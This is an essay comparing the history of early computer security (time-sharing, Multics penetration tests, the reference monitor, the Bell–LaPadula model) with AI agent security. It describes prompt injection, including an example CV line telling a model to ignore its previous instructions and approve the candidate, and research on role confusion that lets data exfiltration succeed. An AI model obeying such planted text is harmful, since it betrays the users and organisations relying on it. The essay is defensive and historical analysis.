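# What the History of Early Computer Security Suggests About Timelines for AI Agent Security

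## Time-sharing computers, AI agents and the basis for comparing them

Computer security became a field in the 1960s, when engineers first let many people use one computer at the same time. Over the next three decades, researchers, military agencies and manufacturers in the United States moved from patching individual holes to a general design principle, then to government criteria for rating commercial products. Since 2022, AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by repeatedly calling software tools, have raised a related problem because they work on people's files, mail and accounts while taking in text that almost anyone may have written. Nearly every step in the older history has a date, so it is a natural place to look for a rough idea of how long the newer problem will take to solve.

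### From batch processing to time-sharing

Most large computers of the 1950s and early 1960s ran in batch mode. A programmer handed in punched cards or a reel of tape, the machine ran the waiting jobs one after another, and the programmer came back later for the output. Computing centres chose this approach mainly for economic reasons, according to *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System*, an early paper on a time-sharing system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). But it slowed programmers down. In *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) estimated that each programming error usually took several hours to remove, if not a whole day.

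Their alternative, also at MIT, was a supervisor program that ran each user's program for a short burst and then moved on to the next. If the supervisor returns to each user's program within about 0.2 seconds, roughly a human reaction time, each person at a typewriter seems to have the machine to themselves. With *n* people active, each gets on average 1/*n* of the machine's speed. The first version served three typewriters and one background job. By 1963, MIT's system could serve up to 24 people at once over the institute's telephone lines (MacKenzie and Pottinger 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*).

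Corbató and colleagues already saw that programs in memory together could interfere with one another or with the supervisor, and they asked for hardware to confine each program to its own area. They worried mainly about accidents. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that hardly anyone in a university minded whether one user could read another's data.

The armed forces did mind. Until then, they had given each secret application its own computer or cleared the machine completely between jobs, as Van Vleck recounts in *B2 Security Evaluation*. Batch processing suited this approach because operators could erase or remove sensitive material before the next job began. A locked room and a careful operator dealt with most of the danger, although Ware (1967) pointed out in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* that a job might print parts of an earlier program left on a reused tape.

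Time-sharing took that safeguard away. Several users' programs now shared main memory, so a fault in the hardware or the supervisor could expose one user's data to another. Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency, speaking at the same 1967 conference as Ware, observed that several memory protection schemes on the market stopped a program from writing outside its area but not from reading there. Such schemes could not keep classified data secret from other users' programs. Files of different sensitivity also stayed on the system between sessions, so the machine had to control who could open each one. Users worked at terminals in other rooms or buildings, out of the operators' sight, so the machine also had to identify them, and locking the computer room did not protect against anyone already logged in.

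The security risk of a time-sharing computer depended on what its users could do and where they worked. The Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), written by a task force that Ware chaired, ranked systems by how much they let users do, from running a few fixed queries to writing new programs and even new programming languages. The task force judged that existing technology could protect a closed environment, in which cleared users worked at guarded consoles over protected lines, but not an open one, with uncleared users at unguarded consoles.

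### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program that takes text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. On its own it produces only text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model with two further layers of software. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in as new input. The scaffold supplies the particular tools and extras such as memory. With both layers, the model can work in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing what happened. A harness can also pause for a person's approval before certain actions, and how often it does so largely determines how much the agent does unsupervised.

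*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the loop that widely used harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex share. The harness assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model. The loop ends if the model replies with a final answer. If the model requests a tool instead, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it back to the model, first compressing the text if it has grown too long. The usual tools read and write files, run shell commands, search the web, fetch pages and start further agents.

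In a simple example from *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The task takes a mail search, some retrieval and a write to disk, and it brings the full text of those emails, whoever sent them, into the same conversation as the user's request.

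### Why prompt injection works

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material an agent will read, causing the agent to follow the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's line as one piece of text, and may act on either.

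Developers try to mark the difference by tagging each part of a model's input as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. They train the model to rank these sources, so that it uses a web page fetched by a tool as information and never follows instructions in it. However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states, using identical text under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only what the tags changed. When the model processed injected text, the classifiers identified it as the role it imitated rather than the role on its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

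Mixing commands with data is an old mistake. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so people could operate the switch by whistling. AT&T's redesign moved the signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Databases have a similar fix for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The programmer sends the query and the user's input separately, and the database engine never treats the input as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such second channel, because it uses everything it receives to predict the next token.

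*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves mathematically that the usual model design, which converts instructions and data into vectors in the same space, cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something enforces a separation between the two. The proof applies to the model itself and does not rule out using ordinary software around it to limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. David C recommends such limits because a model is an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper with real powers that a stranger may always be able to mislead.

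### Policy, access control, trusted computing base and assurance

Any secure system, old or new, raises the same basic questions. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson lists them as what the system is supposed to do (policy), how it does it (mechanism) and whether it really works (assurance).

A security policy is a set of rules on who or what may do which things to which data. One example is the military rule that nobody without clearance may read classified files. Christodorescu and colleagues write out another for an agent whose user has asked it to comment on issue 745 of a software project. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may access nothing else. The military rule covered everyone for years, whereas the agent's policy is created when the user types the request, and the next request will need a new one.

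Access control is the most common mechanism for enforcing a policy. In Lampson's account, a guard checks each request before it reaches the resource. The guard must establish who is making the request (authentication) and what that party is allowed to do (authorization). The reference monitor, the central design principle in the history of early computer security, is an especially strict guard.

The trusted computing base, or TCB, consists of all the parts of a system that must work correctly for the policy to hold, so its contents depend on the policy. If an office network's only rule is that its machines may reach the web and nothing else on the internet, then, as Lampson explains, the TCB is just the firewall. If a second rule forbids running downloaded software, the TCB also includes the browser and its settings. Likewise, if only a model's training keeps an agent from mailing out a confidential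 file, the model is part of the TCB.

Assurance is the evidence that a system enforces its policy. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, separates assurance requirements from feature requirements. For example, a password prompt is a feature, and assurance is the evidence that no one can bypass it. Years of trouble-free use provide limited assurance. Lampson notes that systems with many happy users often contain thousands of bugs, because ordinary use reaches very few of a system's possible states, and attackers look for the others.

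### Six stages for comparing the two histories

Time-sharing computers and AI agents are alike in structure. On a time-sharing computer, untrusted programs acted for many parties on shared memory and files. In an agent, untrusted text from many parties can steer actions on shared mailboxes, documents and accounts. The most obvious difference is that a program is fixed, so an analyst can study it before it runs, whereas a model may behave differently when given the same prompt twice.

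Dating a technology by stages has a precedent in software engineering. Redwine and Riddle, whose work Pfleeger (1998) summarises, followed a range of software technologies through six phases, from basic research to popularization. Their phases do not include a check of the product by an outside body, which is a large part of the history of security, so the stages below add one.

| Stage | Reached when | Not enough |
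|---|---|---|
| Problem stated | A public source describes the threat in general terms and finds no adequate answer in existing systems | A report of one bug |
| Design principle | Someone publishes a rule that many builders could follow, and against which others could check the result | A fix for a known attack |
| Working prototype | A running system follows the principle and does real tasks | A paper design or a mathematical model |
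| Evaluation criteria | A body independent of the builders publishes requirements for rating products | A vendor's own test |
| First evaluated product | Such a body rates a product that customers can buy | A product that its maker describes as compliant |
| Routine use | Ordinary organisations rely on the mechanism to enforce a policy in daily work | A feature that ships and sits idle |

Some of these are easy to date. The 1967 conference session meets the test for a stated problem because Peters described the threat in public and, as MacKenzie and Pottinger report, the National Security Agency judged that neither the university systems nor the new commercial ones had an adequate solution. The first edition of the Orange Book appeared on 15 August 1983.

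The date of routine use is the hard one to establish, because a mechanism can be installed everywhere and still do nothing. Van Vleck reports that Honeywell, which sold Multics, included the military's classification controls in all copies but shipped them all with every user and all data set to the lowest level. The controls had no effect until a customer changed the settings, so counting copies sold would date routine use far too early.

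The stages need not arrive in order. A standards body could publish criteria for agents before anyone has agreed on a design principle, which would be a real difference between the two histories. Reaching a stage also does not make a system safe, because the stages track what a field has produced, and an evaluated product can still have vulnerabilities.

### What one historical case can say about duration

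The older history is a single case, so it gives no information about how much the length of a step varies (the usual formula for sample variance divides by the number of cases minus one, which here is zero). If a step took eleven years, we can't tell whether that was typical, quick or slow, and any margin we put around eleven years to forecast the same step for agents would be invented. For a stage that never arrived, we have only a minimum time.

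Redwine and Riddle studied many cases, so their results give a range. In Pfleeger's summary, technologies took 11 to 23 years to go from first idea to being ready for general use, with a mean of 17. But the sample put the operating system Unix and the programming language Smalltalk-80 alongside cost models and an Air Force regulation. An average over such a mixture is a loose guide to any one item in it, and an even looser one to AI agents, which are unlike anything in the sample. Pfleeger suggests that future studies sort technologies into classes that are easier to compare.

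A single well-documented case can show which steps were slow and why, and some of those causes are more likely than others to recur in another field. In 1976 the Office of the Secretary of Defense directed the Air Force division that had led much of the research to discontinue its work on computer security. That delay resulted from one department's decision, and there is no reason to expect a field with other funders to lose the same amount of time. The Defense Science Board's task force faced a difficulty that came from the systems themselves, because operating systems were so large and complex that nobody could test every condition that might arise. Where AI agents present the same difficulty, the delay it caused is at least relevant, though how long it will last this time depends on tools and budgets that the engineers of 1970 did not have.

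## Breaking and patching the first time-sharing systems, 1961–1974

For most of the 1960s, programmers secured time-sharing computers by waiting for someone to find a hole and then closing it. The American military began to doubt this approach in 1967. By 1974, teams working for the military had broken into several leading operating systems, and some of the testers had concluded that patching would never make those systems safe.

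### Passwords and private files on CTSS

In 1961 Corbató's group at MIT designed what became known as the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS). Its passwords were mostly for bookkeeping. Van Vleck explains that computer time was scarce, so the supervisor program had to identify whose allowance to charge and prevent users from altering the accounts. At first people could share files only within their own work group. In September 1965 the programmers let users link to other people's files, with permission, and added a private mode that restricted a file to its owner.

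The passwords leaked repeatedly. *Case Studies of Protection System Failures* (Saltzer, 1975), a set of notes for an MIT course, describes several of the leaks. When a program asked for more memory, the early CTSS supervisor gave it a block without clearing the old contents. One user knew that an administrator's program updated the password file every midnight, and guessed that it copied the file into memory. The user wrote a program that started just before midnight, asked for the maximum amount of memory every few seconds and searched whatever it received for the user's own password. The user expected other people's passwords to be next to it, and the program found them there.

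Other leaks took no skill. The administrator kept a printed list of users to avoid giving two people the same name, and the printout included their passwords. A student found an old copy in a wastebasket. Another time, the administrator was editing the user list while an operator edited the message of the day, a notice everyone saw when they logged in. The editing program used the same temporary file for both, and the full list of passwords ended up at the bottom of the notice.

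CTSS also let users send messages to the operator's terminal, under a banner warning that the text came from a user. Messages could be any length, so a user could start with enough blank lines to push the banner out of sight, then add what looked like a system instruction to mount a tape or shut the machine down. This attack closely resembles prompt injection, except that it targets a person.

Each of these holes was easy to close once someone understood it. But people often described failures to Saltzer only after he had promised strict confidence, and many of these failures duplicated ones already well known on other systems. Programmers were therefore repeating repairs that had already been made at other sites.

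### The 1967 conference session and the Ware Report

By the time Ware and Peters spoke at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in 1967, Ware's employer, the research organisation RAND, had already tried breaking into some early time-sharing systems for the government. Peters told the audience to treat users' programs as hostile, whereas CTSS's designers had mainly worried about accidents. He said the operating system had to protect the whole machine, and its builders had to demonstrate its security to someone with the authority to approve it. To make that possible, he wanted the most sensitive code kept to a few small, well-tested units, certified free of errors for all possible inputs and timings.

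Peters thought a properly designed monitor would probably cost at most 10 percent more than one just good enough to run several programs at once. The estimate had little basis because, as MacKenzie and Pottinger point out, Peters did little more than sketch how such a monitor might work. Nobody at the time knew how to certify code as error-free for every possible input, so nobody could have estimated the cost of doing so.

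That same year, a large defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on an IBM mainframe that it was using for a classified aircraft project. The Department of Defense found that it had no policy for this. The request and similar worries led to the task force under Ware, which formed in October 1967 and delivered its report in February 1970. The task force wrote that designers were "still on the steep part of the learning curve". Security directives at the time prohibited resource-sharing systems, and in its covering memorandum to the Defense Science Board the task force asked for them to be changed immediately so that contractors and military centres could run some of these systems and learn from them.

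Lipner writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that two of the task force's findings mattered most for later work. The first was that existing technology could not protect an open system with uncleared users. The second was that buyers should not expect ordinary commercial software to have the necessary controls, since its designers had never included them. Both findings were a problem for the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which by 1970 wanted to handle classified and unclassified missions on one mainframe with uncleared users logged in. Most of its cargo and passenger flights were unclassified, but it occasionally flew classified missions with the same aircraft and crews.

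The task force marked the Defense Science Board report CONFIDENTIAL because it worried that people would take the document for official policy. It admitted that readers could find everything in the report in a well-stocked technical library. The marking kept the report within the national security community until RAND reissued it publicly in October 1979, even though Ware's covering memorandum had recommended sending it to industry research groups.

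It is hard to say how much the secrecy delayed the field. The task force's technical panel included Saltzer, someone from IBM, and James Anderson, who later led the 1972 study that proposed the reference monitor, so members could take the ideas into their later work. Readers with clearance were also slow to act. Roger Schell, an Air Force major who later commissioned Anderson's study, complained that Ware's panel had listed the problems and offered "almost nothing by way of solutions". The lack of solutions probably delayed the field more than the secrecy did.

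### ADEPT-50 and the high-water mark

While the task force was meeting, the System Development Corporation, a company spun off from RAND, was building ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that handled classified files. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for it. ADEPT-50 labelled its files by classification. Under a rule called the high-water mark, each new file got the same label as the most sensitive file the user had opened so far in that session.

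Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance opens an unclassified map and saves some notes, which are unclassified. The analyst then opens a Secret table of aircraft ranges, which raises the mark to Secret, and saves a second set of notes. These notes are Secret even if every word in them comes from the map.

The rule keeps copied secret text from ending up in a file with a lower label. But labels drift upwards, so someone has to review files and lower the labels that are too high. The rule also misses a case that worried Ware's task force, which had proposed a similar rule. A weapon's calculated range may be more sensitive than any of the figures used to calculate it, but the high-water mark never rises above the highest label among the inputs.

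Several defence programmes considered using ADEPT-50, but in 1969 a review sponsored by the Air Force judged its risks and limitations too great and advised looking at other research systems or commercial products. Projects that had planned to use ADEPT-50 wound down, and its development eventually stopped. Lipner regards this as a significant loss because the Air Force gave up a possible answer to its multilevel problem. He also sees it as an early sign of the military's shift towards commercial operating systems. The military's needs remained, so the next step was to find out how secure the commercial systems were.

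### Two penetration tests

The Defense Intelligence Agency ran an on-line system, DIAOLS, on GECOS, General Electric's operating system for large computers, and hoped to use it for several levels of classified data at once. The agency had already tested it extensively in-house when teams from across the intelligence community tried to break in, from July 1971 to August 1972. An official history quoted by Van Vleck calls the result "a disaster" for the agency. The testers had penetrated GECOS so thoroughly that they were controlling it from a distant terminal. Some officials proposed more tests, but DIAOLS never received approval for multilevel use.

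GECOS had been an easy target because its designers had not made security a priority. Multics was harder because MIT had designed it, as the successor to CTSS, with security as an explicit goal. The Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted to use Multics for a mixture of Secret and Top Secret work. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes an attempt to break the system's security between March 1972 and June 1973.

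The effort took less than half of one person's time. The team aimed to find one weakness in each of three areas: hardware, software and operating procedures. They would guess at a weakness, check whether it existed, practise the attack on a Multics machine at an Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, and then use it on the machine at MIT. Like real spies, they tried to read or change sensitive data without the staff noticing.

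To test the hardware, the team wrote a program that ran in the background for 1,100 hours over a year and attempted a forbidden operation about once a minute. The program never detected a component failure, but while experimenting with it, the team found a sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its access checks.

One of the software holes was in the routine that protected the supervisor from the programs that called it. A user's program could give the supervisor an address at which to store a result, and the routine checked that the user was allowed to write there. The team supplied an address that changed each time the machine looked it up, so the routine checked a harmless location and the supervisor then wrote to a protected one.

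With holes like these, the team could change the identity Multics had recorded for a logged-in user and impersonate anyone, including the system administrator. They could also reset the dates showing when a file was last used or modified. They then planted a trap door, a hidden entrance that opened to a 72-bit password, in a supervisor routine at MIT. When they learned that MIT was about to rewrite that routine, they moved the trap door to another one. To show how far a trap door could spread, they slipped a change that could have contained one into the software MIT was preparing for the next Multics computer, the Honeywell 6180. The change went out to every 6180 installation.

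Karger and Schell estimated the total at 257 hours of work and $1,560 in computer charges. Forging a user's identity took 15 of those hours and the trap door took 18. The estimates leave out the hardware-testing program and unscrambling the stored passwords. The team also had a Multics machine to practise on and the system's program listings, although the listings were public. Even so, they thought that a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience programming Multics could have done the work, and that a foreign intelligence service would hardly notice a bill several hundred times larger.

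Although they had broken into Multics, Karger and Schell judged it significantly better than its competitors and a sound base for a secure system, provided that someone restructured it around a small security kernel. Schell was the leading advocate of that approach, so he was not neutral about it. The evidence from the break-ins did not depend on his opinion, because they had all worked or at least passed a basic trial.

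### The flaw hypothesis method

Testing a feature is straightforward because its specification describes what should happen, but testers have no such specification for flaws. Clark Weissman and colleagues at the System Development Corporation therefore had testers write down guesses about what might be wrong and then check each one. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, divides the method into four stages: generating possible flaws, confirming them, generalising from them and eliminating them.

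A flaw from Saltzer's notes shows how the stages fit together. A supervisor routine checks that the user has the right to delete a file, then deletes it. The file's name sits in memory that the user can change. A tester reading the design might hypothesise that the user could swap in a different name between the check and the deletion. To confirm the hypothesis, the tester reads the code at a desk and, if doubt remains, tries the attack on a running system. Most hypotheses never reach a live test. To generalise, the tester looks for other routines that check something in the user's memory and then read it again. Saltzer knew of one time-sharing system in which testers had found several dozen such routines. Copying the user's data into protected memory before checking it eliminates all of these flaws.

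In 1973, researchers at MIT searched the Multics supervisor for problems of this type. They found many, at least eight of them exploitable. The problems were easily repaired by copying the data first.

The method made testing more systematic, but it still relied on people guessing correctly what flaws a system might have. Past experience was one of the main sources of these guesses, so testers were best at finding the kinds of flaw they had seen before. *Security Test and Evaluation Tools* (Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood, 1974) described the techniques of the day as "quite primitive", consisting mostly of reading source code by hand.

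### The case against penetrate and patch

Testing can prove that a system has a hole, but a test that finds none is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because the testers may only have run out of time or ideas. Karger and Schell made this point about expert testing teams in general, and their own study illustrates it. They did not try to find more than one weakness in each area and had no doubt that others remained.

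Weissman adds that the vendor has to fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. As a made-up example, suppose a system has 100 flaws, testers find and fix 90, and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding each of the other ten. The attacker misses all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and so gets in about two times out of three.

Systems usually keep changing while they are being tested, which limits how far repeated testing can reduce the number of flaws. If a system has *N* flaws, each round of testing removes a fraction *r* of them, and new code and faulty repairs add *k* more, then the next round starts with (1 − *r*)*N* + *k* flaws. Over many rounds, the number settles at *k*/*r*. If each round removes half the flaws and 20 are added, for example, the number levels off at 40. Patching brings it to zero only if the changes stop adding flaws. The same calculation applies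 to any software still under development, including the programs that run AI agents.

Nobody measured *r* or *k* for Multics, but *k* was clearly above zero. Honeywell told Karger and Schell informally that the hardware hole came from a modification to the processor at MIT, and that engineers then copied it to every other machine. The 6180 happened to fix all the holes in their report. But the first time one of the Air Force analysts logged in to a 6180, a routine test hit a new hardware fault and crashed the system.

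MIT's own records are more encouraging. *Multics Security Holes List, Revision 6* (Saltzer and Hunt, 1974) lists 22 known problems that were still open that February. Nine could only deny service to other users, while the rest could expose or alter information. Saltzer wrote in the covering note that no hole found so far was a fundamental design error, and that programmers could correct them all without changing the system's basic assumptions.

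This could be true even if Karger and Schell were right that patches could not cure the weakness of contemporary systems. Saltzer was talking about the holes on the list, and they were worried about the ones that nobody had found. Several entries on the list describe repairs that had dealt with common accidents but left a determined attacker a way through. One concerned the linker, the part of the supervisor that connects a program to the routines it uses. The programmers had fixed every known bug of that kind in the linker, could not be sure there were no others, and planned to move it out of the supervisor's most privileged area.

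Repairs also took a long time to reach every part of the system. The 6180 checked users' addresses in hardware, which should have ended the trick with the changing address. But more than 20 percent of the routines in the supervisor's innermost layer still came from an old compiler, whose code could defeat the new check. Ordinary users could still call the function that Karger and Schell's team had used to reset file dates, although Honeywell had received a briefing on the team's results in spring 1973.

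Still, patching achieved a good deal. According to Multicians, a website on the history of Multics, programmers removed many software bugs as they moved security features into the 6180's hardware, and nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180 Multics. A good back door is hard to discover, so this, like a passed test, doesn't prove that there were none. The best results came from repairs that removed a whole class of flaw, as the 1973 search did. Closing one hole at a time mostly helped against accidents and casual intruders.

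That could be enough for a university. The likely attacker at MIT was a curious student, and a break-in usually meant some lost computer time and embarrassment. Saltzer restricted copies of the list of holes so that his colleagues could fix them on a schedule instead of in a rush. Schell received a copy. A few months later, he and Karger argued that secrecy could not protect a flawed system and tended to delay a proper solution. They were writing about military computers, though, where the attacker might be a foreign government with years to work.

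Even there, they thought patching could help as long as the system's users were reasonably trustworthy. They advised the Pentagon's data centre to add classification labels to Multics, review the operating system for security holes and admit only users with at least a Secret clearance. The centre eventually installed six Multics computers. Two held data at more than one classification level, and everyone who used the machines with classified data had a clearance.

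## The reference monitor and the Bell–LaPadula model, 1972–1976

The break-ins of the early 1970s gave the Air Force good evidence that its computers were insecure, but did not show what a secure computer would look like. A panel of experts proposed a description in 1972. By 1976 researchers at MITRE, a non-profit corporation that advised the Air Force, had built a small security kernel based on the panel's proposal and developed a mathematical model of the rules it should enforce.

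### The Anderson panel

Schell joined the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division in the summer of 1971, after doctoral research with the Multics group at MIT. His commanding officer, Colonel Edmund Gaines, pressed him to get expert support for the division's security work, according to Lipner, who was then at MITRE and sat on the resulting panel. Anderson led the panel with Edward Glaser, another veteran of Ware's task force. Other members came from the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, partly to imply that the intelligence community endorsed the findings. The panel met six times between February and September 1972, and its report came out in October.

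Officers from ten Air Force commands told the panel what they needed, and almost all wanted multilevel systems. According to Anderson (1972) in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, two commands, one of them the Military Airlift Command, expected less than one percent of the data on their planned systems to be classified. They still had to protect the whole system, because any program on it might reach the classified data.

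In the meantime, commands bought separate computers for secret work, ran it at night with the outside terminals disconnected, or cleared every user to the highest level on the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) put the cost of these workarounds at about $100 million a year. The panel started from $347 million in annual spending and judged that the workarounds made an average system about 40 percent more expensive. Without them, spending would have been $248 million ($347 million divided by 1.4), or $99 million less. (A footnote treats the 40 percent as a share of the total instead, which would give $139 million.) The panel's figures for single systems ran from 10 percent to over 100. At 10 percent, the workarounds would have cost about $32 million a year.

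The panel proposed spending $8 million over six years to develop a secure multilevel prototype. Building the prototype would take $7 million of that, and the mathematical model only $300,000. Secure terminals, interim repairs to existing systems and longer-term research would cost another $21.55 million. Even by the low estimate of the waste, the savings would cover the whole plan within a year if the research worked and the Air Force then replaced its systems. IBM had recently announced plans to spend $40 million on computer security over five years, but the panel thought this money would go mainly into improving an existing product.

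Anderson's panel also estimated that someone who knew a commercial system could break into it for less than $3,000. Repairing all the known flaws would cost about $500,000 and raise the attacker's cost to $8,000. In one recent case, engineers had spent 10 to 15 person-years making more than 250 changes to a large operating system after a successful break-in. Testers broke in again in less than one person-week. The panel expected a complete redesign to cost over $10 million for each type of system and to block the attacker altogether. The repair figures drew on experience, but the prediction about a redesign was untested because nobody had yet built such a system.

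### What a reference monitor has to do

In the panel's scheme, a subject is anything that can act, such as a user or a running program, and an object is anything a subject can act on, such as a file, a program or a printer. The permissions form a matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists what that subject may do to that object, such as read it or run it. A reference monitor checks every attempted access against the matrix. Anderson traced the idea to earlier work by Butler Lampson and by Scott Graham and Peter Denning. The panel added three requirements for any mechanism that checks access.

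The mechanism that implements the reference monitor must be tamper-proof, because a program that could alter it could grant itself any access. It must always be invoked, because if some programs can skip the check, the system's security depends on those programs too, and they must also be tamper-proof and open to analysis. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

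Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the Honeywell successor to the GECOS system that intelligence teams had penetrated. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, a crude form of reference monitor. But programs had to call the supervisor to read a file or print, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself counted as the reference monitor, it was far too big, because GCOS III and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The successful break-ins had also shown that it was not tamper-proof.

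The reference monitor covers only what happens inside the machine. The panel assumed that other measures would identify users correctly, guard the building and protect the telephone lines, and that the hardware would work.

### The security kernel

A security kernel puts access checks in a small core beneath the rest of the operating system. The panel favoured computers that used descriptors, which are one or more words of memory that specify an object and what a program may do with it. The hardware can check the descriptor every time the program refers to that object.

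A program that needs to read a file can't reach the disk on its own, so it calls a kernel routine and gives the file's name. The kernel checks whether the user may read the file and, if so, adds a read-only descriptor to the program's table. From then on, the hardware checks each reference against the table and blocks any attempt to write to the file.

Programs cannot tamper with this arrangement as long as only the kernel can change the tables. The panel was wary of the Burroughs 6700 because users' programs could access some of its descriptors. The hardware applies the check to every program, including the parts of the operating system outside the kernel, so none can skip it. The kernel's software can stay small because the hardware does the repeated checking.

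MITRE built a demonstration kernel for the PDP-11/45, a Digital Equipment Corporation minicomputer. MacKenzie and Pottinger count about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, which made it at least 200 times smaller than GCOS III. The comparison is imperfect because GCOS III ran large mainframes and did far more for its users. Later kernels were also considerably more complex. But a careful reader could get through all 1,000 instructions of the demonstration kernel. A few cleared programmers could also write them in a guarded room, which made it much harder for a foreign agent to plant a trap door during development.

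The work moved quickly because one office ran most of it. Schell, Downey and Popek circulated working notes inside the Electronic Systems Division between August and November 1972, and their ideas influenced both the panel's report and MITRE's modelling. The division had started funding projects like those the panel recommended before the report came out.

### The Bell–LaPadula model

An evaluator can check a kernel only against a statement of what it should do. The division paid for two attempts at such a statement between 1972 and 1976. A group at Case Western Reserve University produced a simpler model, and David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE produced the one that became standard. Their first results appeared in *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) on 1 March 1973, five months after the panel's report. Bell and LaPadula borrowed from general systems theory,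 a then fashionable mathematical approach, and treated a computer as something that moves from one state to the next as it answers requests.

The final version dates from 1976. John McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, restated it compactly in 1985. Three parts of the state matter for security:

- *b*, the set of accesses in progress. Each one is a triple (*s*, *o*, *x*), meaning that subject *s* has object *o* open in mode *x*.
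- *M*, the access matrix, which lists the modes each subject has permission to use on each object.
- *f*, which assigns the levels. Every object has a classification. Every subject has a clearance and also a current level, which can be lower than the clearance but never higher.

A level combines a rank, such as Secret, with a set of categories, such as nuclear weapons. One level *dominates* another if its rank is at least as high and it includes all of the other's categories. Secret with the nuclear category dominates Confidential with the nuclear category. Top Secret without the nuclear category does not, even though its rank is higher. For some pairs of levels, therefore, neither dominates the other.

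The model has four modes of access. For each one, two properties restrict the levels.

| Mode | What the subject can do | Simple security property | Star property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | View | Clearance dominates classification | Current level dominates classification |
| Append | Alter without viewing | No condition | Classification dominates current level |
| Write | View and alter | Clearance dominates classification | Classification equals current level |
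| Execute | Neither | No condition | No condition |

The simple security property, often shortened to "no read up", is the ordinary military rule for documents. The other, which Bell and LaPadula wrote as "\*-property", is shortened to "no write down". A third condition, the discretionary security property, requires that the matrix *M* also permit the access. This lets a file's owner further restrict it to the people who need it for their work. A state is secure if every access in *b* meets all three conditions.

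Offices that worked on paper had no written equivalent of the star property. They trusted anyone with a clearance not to copy a secret into an unclassified memo. But computer users rely on programs that other people wrote. Daniel Edwards, a member of the Anderson panel from the National Security Agency, introduced the term "Trojan horse" for a program that does its advertised job while secretly breaking the security rules.

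### How the star property stops a Trojan horse

Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance runs a borrowed program that formats reports. Its author has no clearance. The program contains hidden instructions to copy whatever it formats into NOTES, an unclassified file the author can read. The program runs with the analyst's clearance and current level, both Secret.

The program first requests read access to the analyst's Secret report, as the analyst wanted. The kernel grants it because the clearance and the current level both dominate Secret and the matrix allows the analyst to read the file.

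Then the program requests append access to NOTES. The author has set the matrix to let anyone append, which satisfies the discretionary property. The simple security property has no condition on appending, and it would also allow write access, because a Secret clearance dominates Unclassified. Only the star property blocks the request. It requires the classification of NOTES to dominate the program's current level, and Unclassified does not dominate Secret, so the kernel refuses.

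The kernel only compares two labels and doesn't need to determine whether the program is trustworthy, so it doesn't matter how the program's author disguised the copying or whether anyone inspected the program. ADEPT-50 also guarded against such leaks, but it did so by raising the label on new files, whereas under the star property the kernel refuses the access.

The program could still read the report into its working memory, close the file, lower its current level to Unclassified and then append what it read to NOTES. It never has both files open at once, so every state is secure by the definition. McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, pointed out this problem with letting processes that have memory lower their levels freely. To prevent this, a kernel has to do something the three properties do not require, such as wiping a program's memory whenever its level drops.

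### The Basic Security Theorem and System Z

Bell and LaPadula also proved the Basic Security Theorem, which applies to a system with an initial state and a set of allowed actions that change the state. The system is secure if and only if its initial state is secure and every action meets two conditions for each of the three properties. The action must not add an access that would violate the property in the new state, and it must withdraw any existing access that would violate it.

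The proof is by induction from a secure initial state. If one state is secure, the next can be insecure only if a new access violates a property, or if a change to a level or permission makes an existing access violate one. The two conditions rule out both cases. Designers could therefore check each kind of action once, without considering the order in which users performed the actions. In 1979, Schell told an Air Force audience that such theorems made a kernel's design "penetration-proof", provided the kernel followed the model exactly.

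McLean showed how little the theorem establishes. He reversed the star property so that subjects could write down, which would let someone copy secrets into a newspaper. The same theorem held for the reversed model, with almost the same proof. The argument works for nearly any property of a state, good or bad, because it shows only that a system keeps satisfying a definition if it starts out satisfying it and no step violates it. It doesn't show that the definition captures security or that a real kernel satisfies it.

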